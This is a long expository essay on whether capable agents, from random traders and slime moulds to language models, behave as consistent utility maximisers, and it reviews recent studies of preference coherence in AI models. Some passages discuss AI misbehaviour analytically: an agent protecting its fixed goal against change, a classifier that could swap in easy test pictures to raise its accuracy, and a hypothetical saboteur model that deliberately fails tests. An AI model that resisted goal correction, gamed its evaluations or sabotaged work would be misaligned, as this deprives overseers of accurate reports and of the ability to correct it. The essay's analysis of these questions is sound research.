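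In a 1953 essay, the economist Milton Friedman suggested that the leaves on a tree grow roughly where they would if each one wanted as much sunlight as possible, knew the relevant physics and could move instantly to any free position. No leaf does any of this, but Friedman argued that we should judge such a hypothesis by its predictions. This one predicts that leaves will usually be denser on the south side of a tree, but not if something shades that side. He used the example to defend the assumption that businesses maximise profits.

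For leaves themselves, Friedman preferred the explanation that they grow better in sunlight, because it belongs to a theory that covers many other facts. We can also use it to predict where the first hypothesis will fail. If a neighbouring tree falls, the old leaves do not move into the new patch of sunlight.

### Random shoppers

In 1962 the economist Gary Becker showed that people buy less of a good when its price rises even if they spend their money at random. Suppose each shopper has £12 for apples and pears and picks at random from all the ways to spend it, including fractions of a fruit. If apples cost £1, shoppers buy between 0 and 12 apples, and 6 on average. If the price rises to £2, they can buy at most 6, and the average falls to 3.

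This result holds on average, but a quarter of these shoppers would buy more apples after the price rise than before. *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* (Tubaro, 2009) quotes Becker's remark that "households may be irrational and yet markets quite rational".

A random shopper can also look like a maximiser over a short period. In the two-day budget test with apples and pears, someone who spent £10 at random each day would make inconsistent choices only one time in nine. Over 25 days with varied prices, their choices would almost certainly be inconsistent.

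### Random traders

Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, combined random choice with an auction. Each market had 12 traders, as Ladley (2012) explains in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*. Buyers knew what a unit was worth to them and sellers knew what it cost them, but nobody knew anyone else's figures. Buyers made bids, sellers made offers, and a trade took place whenever a bid met an offer.

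Gode and Sunder ran five versions of this market, first with business students and then with programs that picked random prices from 1 to 200. Some programs could pick any price. Others had to avoid losses, so a buyer never bid more than the unit was worth to it and a seller never asked for less than its cost.

The researchers measured efficiency, the traders' total gain as a share of the largest possible gain. The students' markets reached about 99%. The programs that could make losses reached about 90% at best. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) reports that with the no-loss rule, average efficiency ranged from 97.1% to 99.9% across the five markets. In *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, Sunder (2022) recalls that the strategy took one line of code and the two researchers spent months looking for a bug that would explain the result.

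The rule works because it favours the traders who have most to gain. In one of Sunder's markets, economic theory predicted a price of $82 to $86. If each seller asks for a random price between the cost of their unit and $200, a seller whose unit costs $34 will ask for $84 or less about 30% of the time, and one whose unit costs $80 will do so only about 3% of the time. Low-cost sellers therefore tend to sell first.

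The no-loss rule alone does not guarantee the largest total gain. In an example from Tubaro, buyers value five units at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and sellers have five units that cost them 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. The total gain is largest, at 15, when the three cheapest units go to the three buyers who value them most. But if each buyer gets the unit that costs 1 less than they value it, nobody makes a loss and the total gain is only 5. The auction makes this unlikely by giving priority to the highest bid and the lowest offer.

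Gode and Sunder treated the no-loss rule as a budget constraint that the market imposes. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that an auctioneer can stop buyers from bidding money they do not have, but not from bidding more than a unit is worth to them, because only they know that value. The rule is therefore part of the traders' behaviour, and the market did much worse without it. Tubaro agrees, but points out that avoiding losses is much less than maximising. A buyer who values a unit at $100 and follows this rule is as ready to pay $99 as $60.

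The random traders also did worse on other measures. Gjerstad and Shachat report that prices in a typical trading period had a standard deviation of 8.53 for random traders and 1.70 for people. Programs that learned from earlier bids and offers reduced this to 1.74. Cliff and Bruten found in *Zero is Not Enough* that the random traders' average price can be far from the theoretical one when supply and demand are not symmetrical. *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders* (2021) notes that their individual profits were further from the theoretical prediction than people's were. The results also depend on a detail of the auction's rules that others had overlooked, according to *Allocative Efficiency and Traders’ Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior*.

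Gode and Sunder's experiment shows that a group can come close to maximising its total gain when no member is trying to maximise anything. It doesn't show that the members do well for themselves, or that they would do well under other rules. In 2002 Paul Brewer and colleagues ran markets where, immediately after each trade, a new buyer's value and seller's cost replaced the ones just used up. Prices still settled when people traded, but not when the random traders did.

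### Slime moulds and bacteria

Living things without brains can make good choices too. In 2000 Toshiyuki Nakagaki and colleagues let the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single large cell, fill a maze that had food at two points. It withdrew from the dead ends and the longer routes, usually leaving one thick tube along the shortest route or one almost as short. Its tubes widen when more fluid flows through them and shrink when less does, so it can find a short route without a map of the maze.

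Slime moulds can also balance their diet. Audrey Dussutour and colleagues reported in 2010 that slime moulds with a choice of foods spread themselves so that they took in about two parts protein to one part carbohydrate, the mixture they grew best on.

Slime moulds do not always choose consistently. In 2011 Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman offered them foods of different quality, some under bright light, which slime moulds avoid. The choices between pairs of options were transitive. But when the researchers added a third, poorer option, the slime moulds became more likely to choose one of the original two over the other. A fixed utility for each option can't explain this, because adding an option wouldn't change the utilities of the others.

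The bacterium *E. coli* finds food by an even simpler rule. It swims in a straight line for about a second, then tumbles and sets off in a random direction. It tumbles less often if the concentration of an attractive chemical has risen over the last few seconds, so on average it moves towards the source. In 1969 Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it cannot use as food and ignores some that it can. Saying that it maximises the food it can reach therefore fits its behaviour around glucose, but not around these other chemicals.

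### When values interact

The simple rules work because they suit the problems these organisms and traders face. Other problems are much harder. Suppose a traveller has 40 items and room in a bag for 10. If each item adds a fixed amount of utility, the traveller can take the ten most useful. But suppose the torch is useless without its batteries, and a second jumper adds little to the first. The traveller can no longer judge each item separately, and there are about 848 million ways to fill the bag.

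*Computationally Tractable Choice* (Camara, 2021) shows that interactions make maximising hard even without a shared limit on space. Suppose the traveller has to make 30 choices between two items, such as boots or sandals, and umbrella or sun hat. Many kinds of day are equally likely, and each kind goes well if the traveller has at least one of two particular items, such as the boots or the umbrella. The traveller wants the highest chance of a good day.

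If the boots are useful on a given day, a useful umbrella makes that day no better, so the best choice of footwear depends on the traveller's other choices. There are about a billion combinations, and each extra choice doubles the number. If a day with two useful things were twice as good as a day with one, the traveller could make each choice separately, by counting the days on which boots would help and the days on which sandals would.

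Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some method can solve it in polynomial time, which means the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's length. A method that takes n² steps needs 900 for 30 choices and 3,600 for 60. Checking every combination instead takes about 10⁹ steps for 30 choices and 10¹⁸ for 60.

Camara assumes that P ≠ NP, a conjecture which implies that many well-known problems, including the traveller's, have no polynomial-time solution. In a 2018 poll, 88% of theoretical computer scientists believed it. On this assumption, if an agent's utility function treats all its choices alike, the agent can maximise expected utility in polynomial time only if the function is a sum with a separate term for each choice:

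u(x) = f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(xₙ)

Many ordinary goals do not have this form. An investor may care only about total income from many shares and value each extra pound less than the last. The benefit of another pound from one share then depends on how the other shares do. Among investors who care only about total income, only those indifferent to risk have a utility function of the required form.

Some interaction between choices is manageable when the choices play different roles. In another of Camara's examples, someone has to choose where to live and whether to buy sunscreen and a winter coat. For each place, they can decide separately whether to buy the sunscreen and the coat, and then they can choose the place. This works as long as few choices depend directly on each other.

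Camara proves that sums are easy to maximise only when the choices are separate and share no budget. If a traveller is packing items of different weights into a bag with a weight limit, finding the best combination can be hard even when its value is just the sum of the items' values.

An agent may lose little by failing to find the best combination. If the traveller tosses a coin for each of the 30 choices, there is a one in four chance that both things useful for a given kind of day are missing, so on average three-quarters of the days go well. For some other hard problems, *Maximizing Expected Utility for Stochastic Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2010) gives good approximate methods for several broad classes of utility function. An agent that approximates may have to break the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues noted, but it can still do well by its own goal.

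One objection to Camara's result is that it concerns the worst case. Suppose a method takes a minute for 99% of problems and a year for the rest. An agent could run it for a minute and, if it hasn't finished, settle for whatever looks good. In *Tractable Choice*, Camara accepts that this may be perfectly reasonable, but replies that standard expected utility theory requires the best choice every time. This is a good defence of the theorem, but it also means that the theorem does not rule out agents that maximise almost all the time.

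### The number of possible futures

Heylighen argues more broadly that no physically possible agent could maximise a utility function in a realistic environment. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns, so there are about 30⁶⁰, or 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences, more than there are particles in the universe. There are 10²⁰⁰⁰ ways to write a 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Heylighen concludes that an intelligent agent needs many built-in values to direct its attention to the few options worth considering, and that an agent with one overriding utility function would have far too many options to examine.

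A problem can have a huge number of possible answers and still be easy to solve. The product of two 1,000-digit numbers has up to 2,000 digits, so there are about 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible answers, yet a laptop can find the right one in a fraction of a second.

The same is true of many problems that involve sequences of actions. Suppose a driver has to cross a city of 20 by 20 blocks, always heading north or east. There are about 138 billion routes but only 441 junctions. The driver can find the fastest route without listing them all by starting at the destination and working backwards, finding the shortest time from each junction by comparing the roads that lead out of it. This takes about 840 additions, one for each stretch of road.

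This method, called dynamic programming, also works when chance plays a role. *On the Complexity of Decision Making in Possibilistic Decision Trees* (2012) explains that if the agent can write the problem as a decision tree, the method finds the plan with the highest expected utility in time polynomial in the size of the tree. But a tree of all chess games would be far too large. The driver saves so much work because billions of routes pass through the same few junctions. Different chess games can also reach the same position, but by one estimate chess has about 5 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions, which is still too many to go through one by one.

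Heylighen is therefore right that nobody can find perfect chess moves by examining every possibility. But the number of sequences alone does not show that perfect play is impossible. For example, suppose two players take turns adding a whole number from 1 to 30 to a running total, and whoever reaches exactly 930 wins. There are far more than 4 × 10⁸⁸ ways to play this game, yet the second player can always win by bringing the total to a multiple of 31 on every turn.

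An agent with a single goal can also learn what to ignore. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which defeated one of the strongest chess programs in 2017, received no reward except the result of each game. By playing millions of games against itself, it learned to estimate how good a position was and which moves were worth considering. It played extremely well, though not perfectly, without needing several separate values.

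Heylighen's argument is more convincing when there is no fixed list of states. Unlike the driver, who has a map, a builder has no list of everything that could go wrong on a building site. This is a good reason to doubt that any agent maximises exactly there. But an agent with many values can't foresee everything either, so the argument doesn't count against having a single utility function in particular.

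### Reward across many environments

In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula for the intelligence of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the policy can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. Simple environments therefore count for more. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about 1/1,000, and one with a 20-bit program about 1/1,000,000. An agent that gets the maximum reward in the second environment and none anywhere else scores less than an agent that gets 1% of the maximum in the first.

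We can fit a utility function to any policy if we choose the function after seeing the policy, but here each environment comes with its own reward. A ball scores well in an environment that rewards going down and badly in one that rewards going up. To score well in both, an agent has to change its behaviour to suit the reward.

By this definition, maximising reward across many environments takes intelligence because that is what "intelligence" means. The definition is still useful because it separates general ability from success at one task. However, no program can compute K for every environment, and the weights depend on the programming language. Leike and Hutter proved that for any policy a computer can follow, even always taking the same action, some language gives it almost the highest possible score. The measure therefore means little unless we choose the language before we see the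 agent.

### Fitting, achieving and representing utility

An agent's behaviour in one setting can fit a utility function even if the agent has no intelligence. *Revisiting the Houtman-Maks Index* (2026) explains that a computer can check in polynomial time whether some utility function fits a list of prices and purchases, and find one if it exists. Camara cites a 2011 result by Federico Echenique and colleagues that if a finite list of purchases fits some utility function, it also fits one that is easy to maximise. We therefore cannot infer from such a list that the shopper has solved a hard problem.

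Achieving high utility in many settings is much more demanding than achieving it in one. Camara points out that a program can give the best answer to one very hard problem if someone has stored the answer in it. One packing list would be enough for our traveller's trip, but the traveller might need a different list if the forecast were different. An agent shows more ability when it does well on problems that nobody has solved for it in advance.

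Whether the agent represents utilities internally is a separate question. A drinks machine that stores all its choices in a table does not need to, but a table for perfect chess would have about 5 × 10⁴⁴ entries. A chess player of any realistic size therefore has to work out most of its moves during the game. It could do so by scoring positions, or by using a rule that goes directly from the position to a move.

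## Do more capable agents behave more like utility maximisers?

An agent that is capable, in the sense of doing well on many unfamiliar problems, does not obviously need consistent preferences. Several writers on AI have argued that capable agents will nonetheless have them, because such agents will notice that their inconsistencies leave them worse off and remove them.

### Repairing inconsistencies

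Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that self-improving AI systems will be driven to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. By a "drive" he meant a tendency that will be present unless someone deliberately counteracts it. Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009) gives the example of a program that is meant to play both chess and draughts and must decide how to weigh one against the other.

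Suppose the program has no fixed exchange rate between the games. In the morning it gives up two wins at draughts to get one at chess, and in the afternoon it gives up one win at chess to get one at draughts. It ends the day with one fewer win at draughts and the same number at chess. A program that valued a chess win at one and a half draughts wins all day would have refused both exchanges.

Katja Grace's 2021 essay for AI Impacts describes a similar case. An AI assistant buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week for a membership that offers less than the original $5 one. If the assistant wants its owner to have both money and a good membership, it has a reason to change how it chooses.

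Grace calls this pressure a "force" for coherence and thinks it could act in three ways. Agents may correct themselves, their makers may correct them, or consistent agents may outcompete the others. Grace develops only the argument about self-correction and expects the other two to be similar.

Every behaviour fits some utility function, so coherence alone rules nothing out, but Grace argues that it can still make some behaviour more likely. If an agent treats a red ball as worth anything from ten to fifteen blue balls, it will probably repair the inconsistency by settling on a value of about twelve. It is much less likely to end up wanting one particular sequence of red and blue balls for its own sake. Grace therefore expects such repairs to produce agents that look more goal-directed, not agents like Shah's twitching robot. Repairs also reduce the effort an agent wastes on conflicting aims,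 as when two people keep taking the wheel from each other to drive to different places.

The force may be weak. Grace points out that it has not stopped people from making the common choices in Allais's problem. It may not apply at all to a system that has no preferences beyond a tendency to behave in certain ways.

The pressure to remove inconsistencies should weaken as the remaining ones cause smaller losses. If an inconsistency costs a company 10p a week and would cost £1,000 to find and fix, the repair would take about 190 years to pay for itself. Small losses can also persist under competition. More capable agents may find inconsistencies easier to fix, which is a good reason to expect them to fix more. But they may also face many more kinds of choice, and so have more inconsistencies to fix.

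### Doubts about convergence

The AI researcher David Krueger uses the name "convergent rationality" for the idea that intelligent systems tend to become rational pursuers of consequences. In *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* (2019), he suspects that agents which are already fairly rational will sometimes try to become more so, but that self-improvement will not take them past certain limits. He compares this to counting up from zero, where the numbers grow without end but never reach infinity.

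Krueger's main example is a program that learns to label pictures. It will always make some mistakes if some pictures are ambiguous, so a program whose only goal was accuracy would have reason to replace the test pictures with a thousand copies of an easy one. In his experience, ordinary learning programs do not try this even when they could. A strong version of convergent rationality predicts that they would start to, given enough capacity and training.

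Some flaws should disappear when agents redesign themselves. One commenter on Krueger's essay imagines an agent that is rational except for an unshakeable belief that 51 is prime. If it builds a successor, it has no reason to include this belief, because it expects any good reasoner to reach the same conclusion unaided. The successor will then work out that 51 is 3 × 17.

Other limits may persist as agents become more capable. An agent that cares only about the next hour gains nothing by building a successor that plans for years. Krueger sees rationality as largely a design choice, since engineers can make agents short-sighted or give them faulty models of the world. He responds to the argument that rational agents are fitter by pointing out that communication and information processing use resources in the real world, and that people are successful but seem highly irrational.

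Despite his doubts, Krueger sees some reasons to expect convergence. He recalls that an agent without a memory learned to store information in its surroundings, which suggests that limits imposed by engineers may fail in unexpected ways. He also broadly agrees that training on a complex enough task may produce an agent-like process inside a system, because such a process can be the simplest solution. He thinks random changes and selection may push systems past limits that deliberate self-improvement would not cross.

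It is therefore risky to assume either that a powerful system will be a maximiser or that it won't become one. Another commenter adds that even if image-labelling programs never become agents, someone may use the same technology to build an agent.

### Why should goals stay fixed?

An agent can have consistent preferences today and different ones next year. To maximise one utility function over its whole life, it also has to keep the same goal.

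In *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?* (2022), the blogger nostalgebraist asks why we should assume that an advanced AI's final goal would be fixed. In the usual picture, the AI has many abilities, such as inferring what people are thinking, each aimed at some subgoal. Around them is a "wrapper" with a final goal that nothing inside can change.

The usual answer is that an agent protects its goal. A stamp collector who came to care only about coins would collect fewer stamps, so someone who cares only about stamps has a reason to avoid that change. This argument explains why an agent that already has a fixed goal would keep it, but not why training or evolution would produce such an agent. *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?* also drew a reply from a reader who expects learning systems to have a range of goals that depends on the situation and shifts with experience.

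People seem to protect some goals and not others. Most parents would refuse a pill that made them stop caring about their children, but few jazz lovers would pay to make sure they never come to prefer opera. The jazz lover may have a more general goal, such as enjoying music, and be willing to learn what satisfies it. A fixed utility function can describe this. If the jazz lover's deepest goals could change in the same way, we could still write a utility function that depended on the date, but it would not help us predict what they will want next.

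Changing goals does have a drawback. Grace mentions a company that goes through three chief executives with different priorities, expanding into textiles one week and cutting everything outside its main business the next. This gives an agent a reason to prevent such changes, but only if it can foresee them and does not welcome them.

### A survey of intelligence and coherence

In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023), the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that more intelligent agents tend to be less coherent. He tested this by asking scientists he knew for their opinions. Four of them listed 60 entities: AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence.

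Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, entities that people ranked as more intelligent tended to rank as less coherent. The judges agreed fairly well about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence. This may be because the question about coherence combined several ideas, including how well a single fixed utility function explains an entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoids undermining itself.

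Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and suggested another explanation for its result. Crows may be as coherent as sea anemones but seem less so because they are cleverer and we understand fewer of their actions. He also noted that an agent can become less coherent and still achieve more. For example, an agent that applies 80% of its 10 units of ability to its goal applies 8 units, while one that applies 30% of 100 units applies 30. The survey is evidence of how a small group of scientists saw the world in 2023, but it is weak evidence of how coherent anything is.

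### Measuring inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with measurements. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the researchers. They gave a language model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one. Variance measures how much the answers differ from each other. The researchers define error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. If the right answer is 10, it works like this:

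| Model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 12 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 or 14, equally often | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 8 or 12, equally often | 0 | 4 | 1 |

For multiple-choice questions they used a similar formula for probabilities, and for programming tasks they recorded which automatic tests the model's code passed.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. Between them, they fixed software bugs and answered questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety, such as how they would respond to being disconnected. The researchers usually collected at least 30 attempts at each task. They also trained small models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface.

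In every setting, error-incoherence rose as the model reasoned for longer or took more actions. The link with model size was less clear. On easy general knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. On the bowl task, larger models had smaller total error but higher error-incoherence, because bias fell faster than variance. In a later summary, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent.

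Combining several attempts makes the errors more consistent. If bias² and variance are both 4, averaging four independent answers reduces the variance to 1, which lowers error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.2. Actions are harder to combine, because an agent often cannot undo one attempt before making another.

Hägele and colleagues infer that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They think this makes it relatively more important to ensure that training rewards the right things.

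### What error-incoherence leaves out

RobertM objects in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) that the study's measure has little to do with whether an agent pursues coherent goals. A model that almost never errs can have an error-incoherence close to 1 if its few errors are random, and a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0.

The programming tasks show how much the two ideas can differ. If a model passes a test with probability p, its error on that test is 1 − p and its variance is p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence is p. A model that improves from passing 20% of the time to 80% therefore becomes four times as incoherent by this measure. A saboteur that made every program it wrote fail exactly one of ten tests, chosen at random, would pass each test 90% of the time. Its error-incoherence would be 0.9, even though it always pursued a single goal.

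One of the researchers replied to RobertM that "coherence" was a confusing name and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The researcher also agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results implied for advanced AI.

RobertM similarly argues that the small models had a large bias in the bowl task because they could not follow the right path, not because they were aiming somewhere else. Bias can therefore come from a lack of ability as well as from a wrong goal.

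Task difficulty may also explain the link with longer reasoning, since models reason longer about hard questions and may give more scattered answers to them. Hägele and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts had more incoherent errors than the shorter half, though both were about equally accurate.

This comparison controls for how difficult the questions are, but other differences between the questions may still explain the result. For example, if a short argument can support only answer A, while longer arguments can support A, B, C or D, short attempts will agree with each other and long ones will not, whichever model makes them. The study shows that long reasoning and inconsistent errors are correlated, but not that reasoning for longer makes a model less coherent.

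Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. They argue that systems that optimise a fixed objective have "measure zero" among all dynamical systems, which roughly means that a system chosen at random would have no chance of optimising one. RobertM quotes Claude Opus 4.5's reply that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English. This is a good reply because training does not choose systems at random.

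Their better reason is that small random errors add up over a long task unless something corrects them. If each of 100 steps adds an independent error with the same variance, the variance at the end is 100 times that of one step. A thermostat avoids this by responding to the room's actual temperature. Whether a more capable agent stays on course over a long task therefore depends on how well it notices and corrects its own mistakes.

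### Fitting utilities to language models

The strongest evidence that consistency grows with capability comes from asking language models to choose between outcomes. *Utility Engineering* (Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) did this with a list of 510 outcomes. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) reports that in that study a utility function fitted the models' choices, the choices were mostly transitive and stable when repeated, and larger models were more coherent.

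The method gives each outcome a utility and allows for some randomness in a model's choices. It assumes that the further A's utility is above B's, the more likely the model is to choose A over B. In one version, where each utility varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1, the model chooses A about 76% of the time when the gap is 1 and about 92% when it is 2.

A good fit shows that the model's answers are consistent with each other. It does not show that the model's preferences are complete, because the only answers offered are "A" and "B", with no option to decline to rank them. It also does not show that the model would act to bring about the outcomes it chooses.

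### From answers to action

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether such preferences affect what models do. They first fitted utilities to the choices of seven language models in four domains. Three were about saving the lives of people of different religions, people of different nationalities, or animals of different species, and the fourth was about government policies. The fitted utilities predicted choices not used in the fitting with a mean accuracy of 0.944, and never below 0.889.

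The researchers then asked the same models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. They told a model that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model ranked highly in one version and low in the other. A panel of other language models compared the two pieces of work without knowing which outcome each was written for.

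| What the researchers compared | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urging the model to do well, or not | 76.8% |
| Calling the model "world-class" or "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

The favoured outcome made no reliable difference to how well the models wrote. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives did not lead to better essays than having nothing at stake. The models could do better, because they did when the researchers urged them to. Letting them reason before writing did not change the result.

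A maximiser that doubted the sponsor might ignore the offer. But the models did worse work when success would fund something harmful, so they did not ignore consequences entirely. The study is good evidence that models can answer consistently without acting consistently, at least for these tasks and models. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most advanced models of the time. They cite a 2026 study by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did predict their donation advice and which requests they refused, so the gap between answers and action depends on the kind of action.

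### Seven steps and a hundred cases

Ajayi and colleagues doubted that even models' answers are as consistent as earlier work suggested. To be consistent, a model that prefers A to B, and an improved A to the original, should also prefer the improved A to B.

They took 100 outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, changing one property in steps from worst to best. They compared every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each. As an outcome improves, a model should choose it over a given statement at least as often as before. If a model chooses the fourth version 50% of the time and the fifth only 48%, that series fails the test.

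On average, 59.5% of the series passed. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning did best, at 80.1%. When the models compared two versions directly, they identified the better one with an average accuracy of about 97%, so they had not simply misunderstood the order.

The pass rates for the three sizes of GPT-5.4 did not rise steadily with size:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
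| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped all three, and the smallest model with reasoning did better than the largest without it. But another model, GLM-4.5, fell from 79.5% to 70.7% with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that companies may make small models more coherent by training them on the output of larger ones, which also makes it hard to isolate the effect of size.

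Seven different numbers in random order would pass this test only once in 5,040 times, so even Nano's 25% shows a lot of structure. Most of the series that failed came close to rising steadily. But a flat series also passes, so a model can pass by ignoring the changes, for example by always preferring curing a disease to owning a generator, however good the generator.

A failure may also reflect a preferential gap rather than a contradiction. Someone who cannot rank the egg against the album may pick the egg today and the album tomorrow, even if a dollar is added to the egg tomorrow. Forced choices cannot easily distinguish this person from someone with muddled preferences. But in both cases, a single scale of value does not fully explain the answers, and larger models did not reliably fit one better.

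### Economic choices

Models may be more consistent when the options are given as a few numbers. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments described only by their average return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. The models had to answer without reasoning first.

All twelve preferred an investment with a higher return and lower risk whenever the researchers offered one. Their choices among three investments were also largely transitive, with scores from 0.857 to 1.

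They did much worse when the researchers added an option that was clearly inferior to one of the others. Adding it should not change the odds of choosing one original option over the other, but it often did, as it had with slime moulds. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives, and is different from the von Neumann–Morgenstern independence axiom. Scores on this test ranged from 0.122 to 0.920. Many models also tended to choose the investment in a particular position on the list when the two investments were identical. This does no harm by itself, but the same tendency can affect the choice when two options are nearly as good as each other.

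In each of three pairs of models (Qwen 3, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o), the larger model was at least as transitive as the smaller one but more sensitive to the inferior option. For Llama 3.1, the score on the test of that sensitivity fell from 0.920 with 8 billion parameters to 0.763 with 70 billion. Three pairs are too few to establish a trend, but they show that one kind of consistency can improve while another gets worse.

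After correcting for position, Buchanan and Foster fitted each model's choices with the function

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the average return in per cent, σ is the standard deviation and β measures the dislike of risk. Every model had a positive β, from about 0.003 to 0.011. Consider a safe investment with μ = 5 and σ = 10, and a risky one with μ = 10 and σ = 30. If β is 0.003, the safe one is worth about 4.6 and the risky one 7. If β is 0.011, they are worth about 3.6 and −1. Two models can therefore be fairly consistent and still make opposite choices.

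These results show consistent trade-offs between two quantities in one kind of question, but not that a model pursues wealth, or anything else, across tasks.

Developers can also give a model a utility function directly, one of the routes Grace described. Buchanan and Foster trained the smaller Llama model to choose as if β were 0.0045, and its choices on new pairs of investments implied a β of 0.00456. Yet its choices became less consistent on two measures. Its score for transitivity fell from 0.994 to 0.958, and its score on the test with an inferior option fell from 0.920 to 0.800.
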